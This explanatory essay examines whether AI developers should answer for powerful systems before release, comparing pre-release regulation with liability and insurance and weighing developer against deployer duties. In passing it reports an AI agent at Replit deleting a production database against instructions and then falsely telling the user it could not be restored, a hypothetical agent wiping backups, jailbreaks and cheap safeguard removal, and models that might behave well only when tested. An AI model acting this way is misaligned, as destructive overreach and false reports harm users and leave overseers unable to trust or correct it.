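# Developers' accountability before the release of transformative AI, and whether humans stay in control

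## What does it mean to answer for an AI system before it is released?

Accountability before release is the idea that the developer of a powerful AI system should have to justify it to someone who can object, before anyone outside the organisation can use it. The developer is the organisation that trains the AI model and decides whether to release it. Supporters claim that the developer must answer first because it makes the decisive choices and knows most about the result. Critics reply that no one, including the developer, has enough control over such systems, or over the pressures to build them, to answer for them.

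"Answer for" has several meanings in that exchange, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a company is about to release an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no step-by-step instruction. This agent runs a firm's computer systems. It installs updates, opens and closes staff accounts, moves files and deletes unneeded data. The first customer is a payroll firm that pays the wages of 40,000 people who work for other employers. Three weeks after release, an administrator at the payroll firm tells the agent to free some storage. It deletes the wage records and their backups, and the 40,000 people go unpaid.

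### Cause, duty, blame and liability

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many things "responsible" can mean, and Karin Boxer analyzes the story in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, meaning he had a duty. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning he caused it. He held the winter storms responsible instead, and a storm can be responsible in this causal sense. The courts found him legally responsible, and he was also morally responsible for the deaths.

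Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, applied these distinctions to AI. They count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that together suffice for the event. In the payroll case, the agent's delete command meets this broad test, but so do the company's decision to let the agent delete files without asking, the payroll firm's decision to give it access to the backups, and the administrator's vague instruction. Causation alone therefore does very little to settle who is responsible. Porter and colleagues warn in particular against blaming the person causally closest to the event, because that person is often an operator with limited knowledge of the system and limited power over it.

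A duty comes with a role and exists before anything happens. The company plausibly has a duty to find out what its agent does with destructive commands, and the payroll firm plausibly has a duty to keep a copy of its records where the agent can't access it. Having these duties does not make either of them blameworthy when the records are lost, because each may have done all that its role required.

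Blame requires more, and most accounts of it share three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): a causal connection with some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. The encyclopedia's entry on *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that they deserve blame. The company is in much the same position if nothing in its tests hinted at the deletion. Its position is far worse if the agent wiped backups in two of a hundred test runs and somebody filed the result away. The reply to the developer's critics relies on the condition of control. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the less people can control a machine's behaviour, the less fairly anyone can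 hold them responsible for it, which leaves a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame.

Liability is a matter of law and, according to *What's my role?* (2024), can mean paying compensation, obeying a legal order or facing punishment. It often depends on fault. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out the philosopher Joel Feinberg's three-part analysis of fault: the act caused the harm, the act made harm inappropriately likely, and the harm was of the sort the act made likely. But there is also strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, and vicarious liability, under which one party pays for what another did. A company could therefore owe the 40,000 workers money without being at fault, or owe them nothing despite being reckless, because it got lucky.

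On the usual view, an AI system can cause an outcome but can't be responsible for it. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems have no legal personality and lack whatever moral agency requires, whether that is consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act on reasons of their own. They acknowledge that a company does not obviously have those capacities either, and respond by treating its moral agency as the aggregate of its members'. That account may not work for a large organisation. Even if it doesn't, saying that an AI system caused an outcome leaves open who had the duty.

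### Answering to somebody

Someone can have a duty without having to answer to anybody for how they carry it out. Researchers who write about accountability for algorithms mostly use the definition that Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

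Much of what is called accountability does not fit Bovens's model. A company that puts a long safety report on its website is being transparent, but it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about the report and its answers can have consequences. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and the body that asks the questions need not be the one that imposes them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that, on this model, any record can support accountability if it helps such a body examine the party it is questioning, so the agent's test logs matter as much as the safety report.

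Developers can be held accountable for an AI system before it causes harm. Bovens calls accountability "in nature retrospective", but only the conduct has to be in the past, and by the eve of a release much of it is. The company has chosen its training data, run some tests and skipped others, and decided which failures to fix. Bovens also allows for accounts of things not yet done. Some ministers must explain their position to a parliamentary committee before they leave for a meeting in Brussels, and may have to change it if they fail to convince the committee. He also counts a forum's veto among the consequences that an actor may face.

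So each element of the relationship has a counterpart before release, though not always a comfortable one.

| Element | After the wage records are gone | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The company, or the manager who approved the release | The same |
| Forum | A court, a regulator, the payroll firm, the unpaid workers | Whoever has authority to examine the release |
| Obligation to explain | A lawsuit or an official inquiry can create it | It must already exist, in a statute, a contract or a promise |
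| Account | What happened, and why | What the company did in training and testing, and why it expects the agent to be safe enough |
| Judgement | Did the company act badly? | Is the evidence good enough? |
| Consequences | Compensation, fines, lost customers | Refusal, delay, conditions on use |

The forum is the difficult row to fill in before release. After the deletion it forms largely on its own, because a person harmed by someone's blameworthy action almost always gains the standing to demand an explanation, as *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) says. Before release nobody has that standing, so a legislature, a customer or the company has to appoint the forum, and a company that appoints its own can pick a lenient one. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to Bovens's pair as a third party, often with courts as the arbiter between them. The 40,000 workers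 are part of that public, but on the eve of release they do not know that the agent exists.

Judgement also changes, because a forum reviewing a planned release has to assess a forecast rather than something that has already happened, as a court does with the deletion. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration acknowledges in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that nobody can identify every risk before deployment. A system that is judged favourably before release can therefore still cause a disaster afterwards, so a favourable judgement is not a good reason to rule out court action later.

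A before-release duty, which lawyers call *ex ante*, is one the company must meet before it makes the agent available, whether or not harm follows. After-harm liability, or *ex post* liability, arises only once harm has occurred. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) makes a related distinction between "anticipatory" and "remedial" accountability. It gives priority to the anticipatory kind but calls strong remedial regimes no less important. Before-release duties and after-harm liability can overlap. If the company lies to a regulator to get its release approved, the regulator can fine it for the lie even if the agent never deletes anything.

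### The parties

The company in the example is the developer. The term in EU law is "provider", meaning the organisation that places a model on the market. The payroll firm is the deployer, which uses someone else's system in its own work. The administrator is the user. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over some or all of them. The unpaid workers are affected third parties, who have no contract with the developer and never chose the agent.

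NTIA notes that a deployer that fine-tunes a model, which means training it further for its own purposes, becomes a developer of the resulting system. A developer is also usually an organisation, which leads to what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", where outsiders struggle to work out who inside the organisation contributed what. One example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports all played a part. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to place the blame on any single person.

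A forum can get around this by holding the organisation to account as a unit, starting with the person at the top, or judging each individual by what he or she did. Bovens also lists collective accountability, where any member may have to answer for the whole, but finds it hard to reconcile with ordinary ideas of guilt. Judging individuals is fairer but takes much longer. Treating the company as a single actor is quickest, because the forum does not have to find out which engineer gave the agent access to backups.

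### Transformative AI and frontier models

An agent that ruins one payday is a small matter beside the systems that prompt most of this debate. The name for those is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky, who was writing for a grant-making organisation, added a more detailed version, under which a system qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

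- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

"Transformative AI" is a deliberately looser term than "artificial general intelligence", which means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. A system that outdid people in a few important sciences and was useless elsewhere could still be transformative. This looseness also makes the term less clear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to, and Luke Muehlhauser, in *What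 Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often identify such models by setting a threshold for the computation used in training. By contrast, the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* stresses that transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. The company's agent may well run on a frontier model without being transformative, and most frontier models to date have been superseded without any revolution on the scale Karnofsky had in mind.

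People can confirm that a system brought about a new industrial revolution only after it has happened, so if a rule applied to "transformative AI" as such, developers would learn of their duties too late. Karnofsky's detailed version of the definition helps a little, since someone could test before release whether a system can do most paid work. In practice, duties that apply before release have to depend on something observable by then, such as computing power or measured capabilities. Rules based on these measures will cover some harmless systems and may miss a dangerous one.

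### When a system can do harm

Release is one event in a system's life. Maranke Wieringa concluded from a systematic review that accountability has to be established separately for each phase of that life, and *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies this finding to its own tests. The phases for the company's agent are roughly as follows.

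During training the agent practises with real software tools, and if the practice network has a path to the internet, its mistakes can affect other people's machines. The danger is greater during testing, because testers provoke the behaviour that worries them. The company may then put the agent to other internal use, working on the company's own systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this can be riskier than selling it. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may give them access that no customer would get, including to private code, other AI systems and even the controls that start new training runs. Outsiders can see almost nothing of an AI system at work inside its developer, whereas a nuclear plant has government inspectors on site.

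In a limited release, the company gives the agent to a few chosen customers, monitors it, and can still withdraw it. A general release makes the agent available to thousands of deployers, some of whom will use it in ways nobody tested. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy, and the company cannot recall the copies.

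After-harm liability can therefore arise before release. If the agent escapes its test network and wipes a stranger's server before the company has sold anything, the server's owner has still been harmed and might sue.

Laws and companies tend to use the phrase "before deployment", which can mean before public release or before any use at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release; some expressly included internal use. Kwon and Casper found that recent American proposals and statutes also differ on this point. A federal bill of September 2025 provided for enforcement only once a developer releases a system externally, whereas California's SB 53, signed the same month, explicitly addresses internal use but leaves key terms such as "extensively"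 undefined.

If "release" means only the public launch, a company could run its agent on its own servers for a year before it had to explain itself to anyone. A broader definition that includes internal use would make the company accountable before it first runs the agent, but most of the evidence about how the agent behaves comes from running it. Before that first run, the company can answer only for its plans: how it has sealed off the test network, which passwords the agent will hold, who will be watching, and whether that person can switch it off.

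## Why demand accountability before release instead of waiting for harm?

If a developer can offer only plans and forecasts before release, it may seem wiser to allow the release and sue if something goes wrong. A court can then examine what happened, and companies whose systems hurt nobody never have to defend themselves. The threat of a lawsuit might also make developers careful before anyone sues. Economists who study accidents have long asked whether that threat is strong enough, and Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, wrote a classic analysis of the question.

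### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared controlling dangerous activities through regulation, which sets safety standards in advance, with controlling them through liability for harm done. He argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

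People often know more about the risks they create than a regulator does, which favours liability. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives the example of a man felling a tree in his backyard, who knows far better than any agency whether it will land on the neighbour's garage. An agency that can't see individual circumstances has to set one standard for everybody. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident costs between $10,000 and $100,000 depending on who causes it, and the best single standard makes everyone spend $86.12 on precautions. That is too much for those who would do less than $55,000 of harm and too little for those who would do more.

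A frontier developer looks much like the man with the tree, because it chose the training data, ran the tests and saw the failures. But Shavell also considers cases where a regulator knows something the parties don't, and regulation can then correct a party that underestimates the danger. This could easily happen with AI. A government may know from secret intelligence what a terrorist group still lacks, and an agency that hears from every developer may recognise a pattern in faults that each developer has seen only once.

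Companies' limited ability to pay for harm, however, is a reason to demand accountability before release. Liability makes a company careful only about losses it can cover, and Shavell's examples of harm that can exceed an injurer's assets include hotel fires, collapsing dams and nuclear accidents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, is a leading advocate of liability for AI, but he writes in the magazine Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster gets larger.

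A company may also never be sued. Shavell says this can happen when harm takes decades to appear, when it is spread across so many victims that none finds it worth suing, or when it is hard to trace, such as a lung cancer that might have come from the victim's workplace. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, thinks AI fits this description because its harms tend to be systemic and their causes hard to prove. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects most AI harms to be easier to trace than, say, the harm from one company's carbon emissions. Both can be right about different cases. The payroll firm whose wage records vanished knows which agent deleted them, but a voter misled by machine-written propaganda may never find out.

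Administrative cost also favours liability, since courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to check everyone. Shavell (2012) added that courts can examine conduct in more detail because they handle only those cases. This advantage matters less for frontier AI than for an activity like driving, because there are few frontier developers and checking them costs little compared with the losses that worry people most.

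### A worked example

Two of the factors therefore favour liability and two favour regulation, but how much each one matters depends on the size of the harm. In an invented example, a developer is about to release a system with a 0.10% chance of causing 1 trillion dollars of harm. Spending another 100 million dollars on testing and fixing any problems found would cut the chance to 0.05%. The company can pay at most 50 billion dollars in damages.

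In Shavell's model, society wants to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is spending on precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm. The company minimises something smaller:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that somebody sues, and *y* is the most the company can pay. Testing lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points in both cases, but the value of that reduction differs greatly between them.

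| Whose decision | Loss that counts | Expected saving from testing | Worth 100 million dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | 1 trillion | 500 million | Yes |
| The company's, if suit is certain | 50 billion | 25 million | No |
| The company's, with a 50% chance of escaping suit | 25 billion on average | 12.5 million | No |

So society gains 400 million dollars from the testing after paying for it, while the company loses 75 million, or 87.5 million if it has an even chance of escaping suit. Testing loses the company money mainly because it could not pay for the full harm. If it could pay the full trillion, testing would reduce its expected damages by 250 million dollars even with that chance of escape, which is more than the 100 million the testing costs. A company certain to face suit would need to be able to pay about 200 billion dollars before testing was worthwhile. Even a test that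 removed the danger completely would not be worth 100 million dollars to this company, because the entire risk costs it only 50 million in expectation.

A negligence rule gives the company slightly more reason to test than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company that has taken due care owes nothing, so testing would save it the whole 50 million dollars of expected payments. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that a negligence rule can therefore still lead a company to take due care when its assets fall somewhat short of the harm it might cause. But the tests would cost twice the 50 million dollars they save, so the company would still have a financial reason to skip them.

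The model is narrow because it counts only money. Real developers do test their systems, out of conscience or fear of losing customers, and the threat of prison might persuade an executive whom damages would not. No one can measure the difference between a 0.10% and a 0.05% chance of catastrophe, but the conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures. In the model, testing is financially worthwhile for society if it lowers the risk by just 0.01 percentage points, but it is never worthwhile for the company. A duty to test before release avoids this problem because the company must run the tests however little it could pay in damages afterwards.

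### Consent, irreversible harm and the power to stop

Some objections to waiting would remain even if every developer could pay for the harm it caused. One is that, as Weil (2024) observes in *The limits of liability*, developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on third parties "who have no choice in the matter". Unlike customers, the 40,000 workers in the payroll example had no contract in which they could negotiate who pays for what.

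The legal theorist George Fletcher made a similar argument in terms of reciprocity. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but someone who keeps explosives next to a school faces no comparable danger from the school. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that scholars have applied his principle to AI developers, who would then owe compensation without proof of fault. That is a moral argument for liability after harm. Extending it to a duty before release requires the further premise that compensation repairs a loss without making the earlier risk any more acceptable to the person exposed to it. However, drivers don't ask every pedestrian for permission, and a rule that required everyone's consent would prohibit almost all new technology. Societies usually have a public authority decide, on everyone's behalf, which risks people may impose. The argument from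 consent therefore supports a public forum before release more than it supports a veto for each person at risk.

Damages can't make up for some irreversible harms, such as death, because money paid to the family does not compensate the person who died. Courts also don't try to price the loss fully. As Shavell notes, they tend to base damages for a death on lost earnings, so they award little for the deaths of children and old people. Weil's view in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. The worst of them might leave no working court to hear a claim. Release can also be irreversible, if the company publishes the model's weights.

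Blame normally requires knowledge and control, and a developer has more of both just before release than it will have once thousands of customers are running the system. It has the test results and can still decide not to release the system. Shavell uses the same superior knowledge as a reason to leave the company alone until harm occurs. That inference is sound if the company has a good enough reason to act on what it knows, but the developer in the example has a financial reason to skip testing that it knows would be worth 500 million dollars to everyone else.

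### The case for waiting

Opponents of early rules can accept all this and still think that regulators would make things worse. Weil argues that government agencies are in a worse position to understand frontier AI than the companies that build it. Some of their rules would be too strict, others too lax, and a few might do active harm. He also thinks that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but bad at making them discover new ones. This is a serious problem for AI because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so no agency could write rules that guarantee their safety. As a warning, he cites nuclear power in the United States, where he says that the regulation Congress strengthened in 1974 went on to stifle almost entirely the development of an energy source far safer than coal.

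Tests before release can also miss problems. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that Microsoft's Bing threatened users after it went public, and that people got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its launch. Researchers have since removed a model's safeguards with a little extra training, which could cost as little as 200 dollars. Other groups have found that connecting a model to additional tools can give it dangerous abilities it did not show on its own. A capable enough model might also recognise a test and behave well during it. A pre-release check that can't find these problems may do little except reassure people.

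David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. A legislature that writes detailed rules for today's AI systems may lock in tests that the next generation passes easily or that no longer measure anything important. Weil and Arnold (2025) conclude in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a state report about AI policy, that liability suits an uncertain field better. Under liability, nobody has to agree in advance on the size of a disputed risk or on the right precautions, and courts decide once the facts are known.

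But the second half of the dilemma counts against waiting. If a dangerous system is already running hospitals and power grids when the evidence arrives, a court can award damages, but that won't remove the system. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was unsolvable, and *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) mentions one common way out: keeping the rules flexible enough to change as people learn. A duty to justify a release is more flexible than a list of required tests, since the developer can bring whatever evidence fits its system. That flexibility has limits, though, because whoever examines the evidence still needs some idea of what would be good enough.

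The worked example left out the benefits lost to delay. Suppose the system would bring its users benefits worth 10 billion dollars a year. If the tests hold up the release by 15 days, the lost benefits cancel the 400 million dollars that society stood to gain from testing. Many of those benefits would only arrive later, but a patient who dies waiting for a new drug never gets them. However, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show that when courts make mistakes, the risk of unpredictable lawsuits also discourages useful activity, and that safety standards set in advance can encourage it. The law scholar Kevin Frazier worries about premature rules, but he also thinks the norms of AI are still too new for existing tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to work adequately. Weil (2025) describes Frazier's views in *The Case for AI Liability*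 in order to oppose them.

### Weil's repair

Weil accepts that existing tort law can't deter a trillion-dollar disaster and proposes three changes: strict liability, punitive damages for risks too large to compensate, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. He was still presenting the same proposal at a talk advertised by Harvard College (2026).

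Weil proposes an unusual use of punitive damages. Since nobody could collect after a true catastrophe, he wants courts to charge for the risk of one when a system causes smaller harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants suffer 100,000 dollars of harm each, which makes 10 million in ordinary damages. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars, an expected loss of 2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another 20 million dollars in punitive damages. The jury would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that did not happen, but Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before they have seen how the system fails.

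For the developer in the worked example, this method sets punitive damages at 1 billion dollars if the company skipped the tests and 500 million if it did them. The company can afford either. If a near miss were certain to happen and lead to a lawsuit, testing would save the company 500 million dollars in punitive damages, and it would test. But if the chance of a near miss is only 10%, with or without testing, the expected saving in punitive damages falls to 50 million. Adding the original 25 million still leaves the company 25 million short of the cost of testing. The chance has to reach 15% before testing pays.

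A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten when near misses have a 10% chance of happening. That works only while companies can pay the awards. With a 1% chance, the company would owe 100 billion dollars without testing and 50 billion with it, and since either amount would take everything it has, testing saves it nothing in punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that his scheme fails if near misses are unlikely, and that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that trigger punitive damages while doing little about the large one. He proposes tying the award to how much the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one, but the jury would then have to estimate that too. The law is also an obstacle, because American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a high multiple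 of the ordinary ones.

Requiring insurance would work better. If the company had to carry 300 billion dollars of cover, and the insurer set the premium by the expected loss, testing would cut the premium by 150 million dollars, so the company would test. The cover only has to exceed 200 billion dollars, rather than reach a trillion, but that is still an enormous amount for one policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that an industry might reach that level through mutual insurers, like those nuclear plants use, and catastrophe bonds, which pass part of the risk to investors.

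The insurer also has to know whether the developer ran the tests. Shavell points out that compulsory insurance makes people less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions, because they then pay the same premium whatever they do. Testing would then save the developer nothing, whereas under liability without insurance it saved 25 million. Insurers care about a harm only if someone can make their client pay for it, so *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the reach of liability as the limit on what insurers can regulate.

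When those conditions are met, the repair works by bringing back a check before release. Under Weil's scheme, a developer may not deploy a system if it can't convince an insurer that the system is safe enough for an affordable policy and can't raise the capital to insure itself. The insurer becomes the forum, because it questions the company, judges its evidence and can in effect refuse permission. Weil admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation. He disagrees with the regulators' side mainly over who should do the checking, and he prefers someone who will lose money if the answer is wrong.

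### Combining the two, and starting earlier

Shavell favoured using both liability and regulation in most cases. When liability works reasonably well, a regulator can set a lower standard than it otherwise would, because the parties who pose the greatest risks will do more than the minimum to avoid being sued. In his example, if injurers have $80,000 and a 90% chance of facing suit, the best standard drops from $86.12 to $70, and that standard affects only the few who would cause the least harm.

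He also found that liability adds nothing to regulation if injurers have too little money or too good a chance of escaping suit, a limit that advocates of combining the two tend to leave out. In his example, this already happens when injurers have assets of $60,000, can cause up to $100,000 in harm, and have an even chance of escaping suit. The frontier developer could pay for only a twentieth of its catastrophe. Preventing harm on that scale has to depend almost entirely on the before-release duty. Liability may be enough on its own for deleted wage records, because the company can pay for the harm and the victims can trace it.

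Most frontier systems could cause both kinds of harm, so there is good reason to keep both tools. The tools also work together, since test records that a developer produces before release can become evidence in a later lawsuit. There is more disagreement about whether meeting the pre-release duties should protect a company from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer think that it sometimes should, so that judicial errors don't deter useful activity. Weil and Arnold object that granting this protection in return for light duties such as transparency would greatly weaken a company's incentive to take precautions that the rules don't expressly require. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a middle option, which is to treat a powerful system as abnormally dangerous, and hold its developer liable on that basis, unless the developer has shown that the system is safe enough. This gives the company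 a reason to demonstrate safety convincingly. Because so little is known about which precautions work, protection could be reasonable if a developer provides strong evidence of safety, but not if it only completes a checklist.

This all assumes that the danger begins at release, which the Centre for Future Generations disputes. A model that its developer would never release can still be stolen, or get out by accident as Meta's LLaMA did, and AI agents did harm in 2026 while their developers were still testing them. If a fifth of the risk in the worked example came from theft or escape before release, that would be an expected loss of 200 million dollars, and a check just before release would come too late to prevent any of it. Liability applies whenever the harm occurs, but developers would be just as unable to pay for harm that occurs before release.

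The Centre wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts. This is the Collingridge dilemma at its most severe, because a company can't prove a system is safe before training, when there is nothing to test. It makes more sense for regulators to ask for different things at different times. Before training, the company can show how it will protect the weights from thieves. It can present its containment plans before the first run, and test results by release.

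## Should the developer answer first, or the deployer, the user or no one?

Only a developer can supply these plans and results. Whether it should also bear primary responsibility for what its system does depends on what "primary" means. It could mean that the developer bears the largest share of the blame or damages, that its duty comes first because it has to act before anyone else can, or that it must answer by default when nobody else can.

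The earliest duty, the most blame and the default obligation to pay can fall on different parties, so an argument for one doesn't establish the others. Suppose the company in the payroll example tests its agent thoroughly and warns customers that it sometimes deletes backups, and the payroll firm ignores the warning. The company had the earliest duty and carried it out, while the payroll firm deserves most of the blame. If the payroll firm then goes bankrupt, a law might still make the company pay the 40,000 workers by default. Similarly, some countries let people injured by uninsured drivers claim from a fund that motor insurers finance, even though the insurers didn't cause the crash.

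### The case for the developer

The developer knows most about the system, can often prevent harm most cheaply, profits from sales and decides whether to release. NTIA collected public comments on AI accountability and found in them good reasons to hold developers accountable, including developers' "privileged knowledge" and their control over critical early decisions. This knowledge supports giving the developer the earliest duty, because nobody else can act on its test results until it shares them. It is a weaker reason to give the developer the largest share of blame, since a customer who has read the results and ignored them also knows about the danger.

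Under the argument from cost, who should answer first depends on the precaution. Suppose the company could spend 1 million dollars once to make its agent ask for approval before every large deletion. If each of its 5,000 customers had to build the same feature for 2,000 dollars, they would spend 10 million dollars in total, and some would forget. But only the payroll firm knows which folders hold the wage records, and it can cheaply keep an offline copy of those records. The company can therefore fix faults that affect every customer at the lowest cost, while each customer can more cheaply protect whatever is specific to its own business.

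The developer's profit is mainly a reason to make it pay by default. It can charge each of its 5,000 customers slightly more and use the money to compensate the few people the agent harms. Profiting doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong. The payroll firm profits too, because the agent does work that the firm would otherwise pay someone to do.

Unlike the developer's other advantages, the decision to release the agent belongs to the developer alone. Each customer can refuse to use the agent, but only the developer can withhold it from all of them. That is a good argument for requiring the developer to justify itself first. Whether it also deserves blame depends on whether releasing the agent was a bad decision, which is harder to settle.

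### The case for sharing

BSA, the software industry's trade association, made the opposing case in December 2025 in *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*. BSA wants the law to give developers and deployers separate duties that match what each can control, and to hold them liable when they fail to meet them. It opposes strict liability because a developer could then owe damages despite taking every reasonable precaution. BSA argues that it makes no sense to hold an egg vendor liable if a bakery undercooks its pies and the customers get sick.

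BSA has an interest in the outcome because its members would face claims under strict liability, but its argument should still be judged on its merits. The egg comparison works because every baker knows that raw eggs can carry disease and that cooking makes them safe, whereas a payroll firm has no such common knowledge about a new agent. Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, a report on an AI Singapore discussion with people from industry, government and academia, considers whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. The answer depends on how much the developer contributes to the design and whether it alone knows about the flaws. The company's agent resembles a car's brakes more than an egg, because the company trained it to act in particular ways and only the company has the test logs.

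The roundtable also compared developers to universities, which don't answer for what their graduates do. That comparison is less convincing, because a graduate is an adult whom others can blame.

But BSA is right that a deployer's decisions create much of the risk. The Center for Data Innovation told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organisations that operate AI systems, because operators make the most important decisions about how the systems affect society. Other commenters wanted accountability to cover a system's whole life, with each party answering according to its role. NTIA concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable. It wanted developers to tell deployers their systems' intended uses, and deployers to report back on any changes they made and on what happened in practice.

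With small changes to the payroll example, the deployer should answer first. Suppose the company reports in its manual that the agent wiped backups in two of a hundred test runs, and tells customers to keep backups out of the agent's reach. The agent also asks for approval before it deletes anything, unless the customer turns that feature off. To get the work done faster, the payroll firm turns approval off and gives the agent an administrator's password to the live wage database and the backups, and the agent deletes both.

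Here the payroll firm deserves the largest share of the blame. It knew about this danger, could easily have avoided it, and chose the permissions itself. The company still had the earliest duty, and it is fair to ask whether it should have sold an agent that failed so often. More of the blame would shift to the company if its installation program had asked for the administrator's password by default, or if its sales staff had told the payroll firm that the agent was safe to leave unattended.

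*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a real case in which an AI agent disobeyed a customer's correct instruction. Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where AI agents write software, and had told the agent not to touch live data. It wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. Replit's chief executive afterwards announced that the platform would automatically separate live data from data used in development. Replit could protect all its customers at once, so it has more to answer for than Lemkin does, regardless of who trained the underlying model.

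Sometimes the deployer is also the obvious default, because the victim has never dealt with anyone else. Medsker and Virmani give the example of Jake Moffatt, who relied on wrong advice about bereavement fares from Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, and he did not have to find out who had built the chatbot.

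### When the developer publishes the weights

A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults and cut off a customer. It loses all three powers over any copy it lets people download. Norhashim notes that open-source licences commonly limit the developer's liability, and suggests that openness could reduce it further because others can also find the model's flaws. Regulators may struggle to fill the resulting gap in accountability, since they tend to target large companies and many of the people who alter open models work in small groups.

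It seems fair to give the developer a smaller share of the blame when a stranger alters a copy and uses it to do harm, because the developer could not veto the stranger's choice. However, publishing the weights gives the developer a heavier duty before release, because it cannot correct mistakes afterwards. Since people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, the developer has to decide whether the model would be safe enough without them. NTIA recorded a comment from a group called ARC that supports this kind of test. ARC said that testing a system under the terms of its intended use was not enough, and that evaluators should also be able to fine-tune it and connect it to specialised tools.

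### Many hands and the nearest person

Dividing responsibility between organisations still leaves the problem of many hands inside each one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), writing about government officials, rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively. He preferred to ask what each person caused and how willingly they did it, and to examine each excuse separately.

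An engineer may have filed away the results of a test in which the agent wiped backups. She might say she told her manager, and he might say he never got the message. If the company kept its records, someone can find out who is right.

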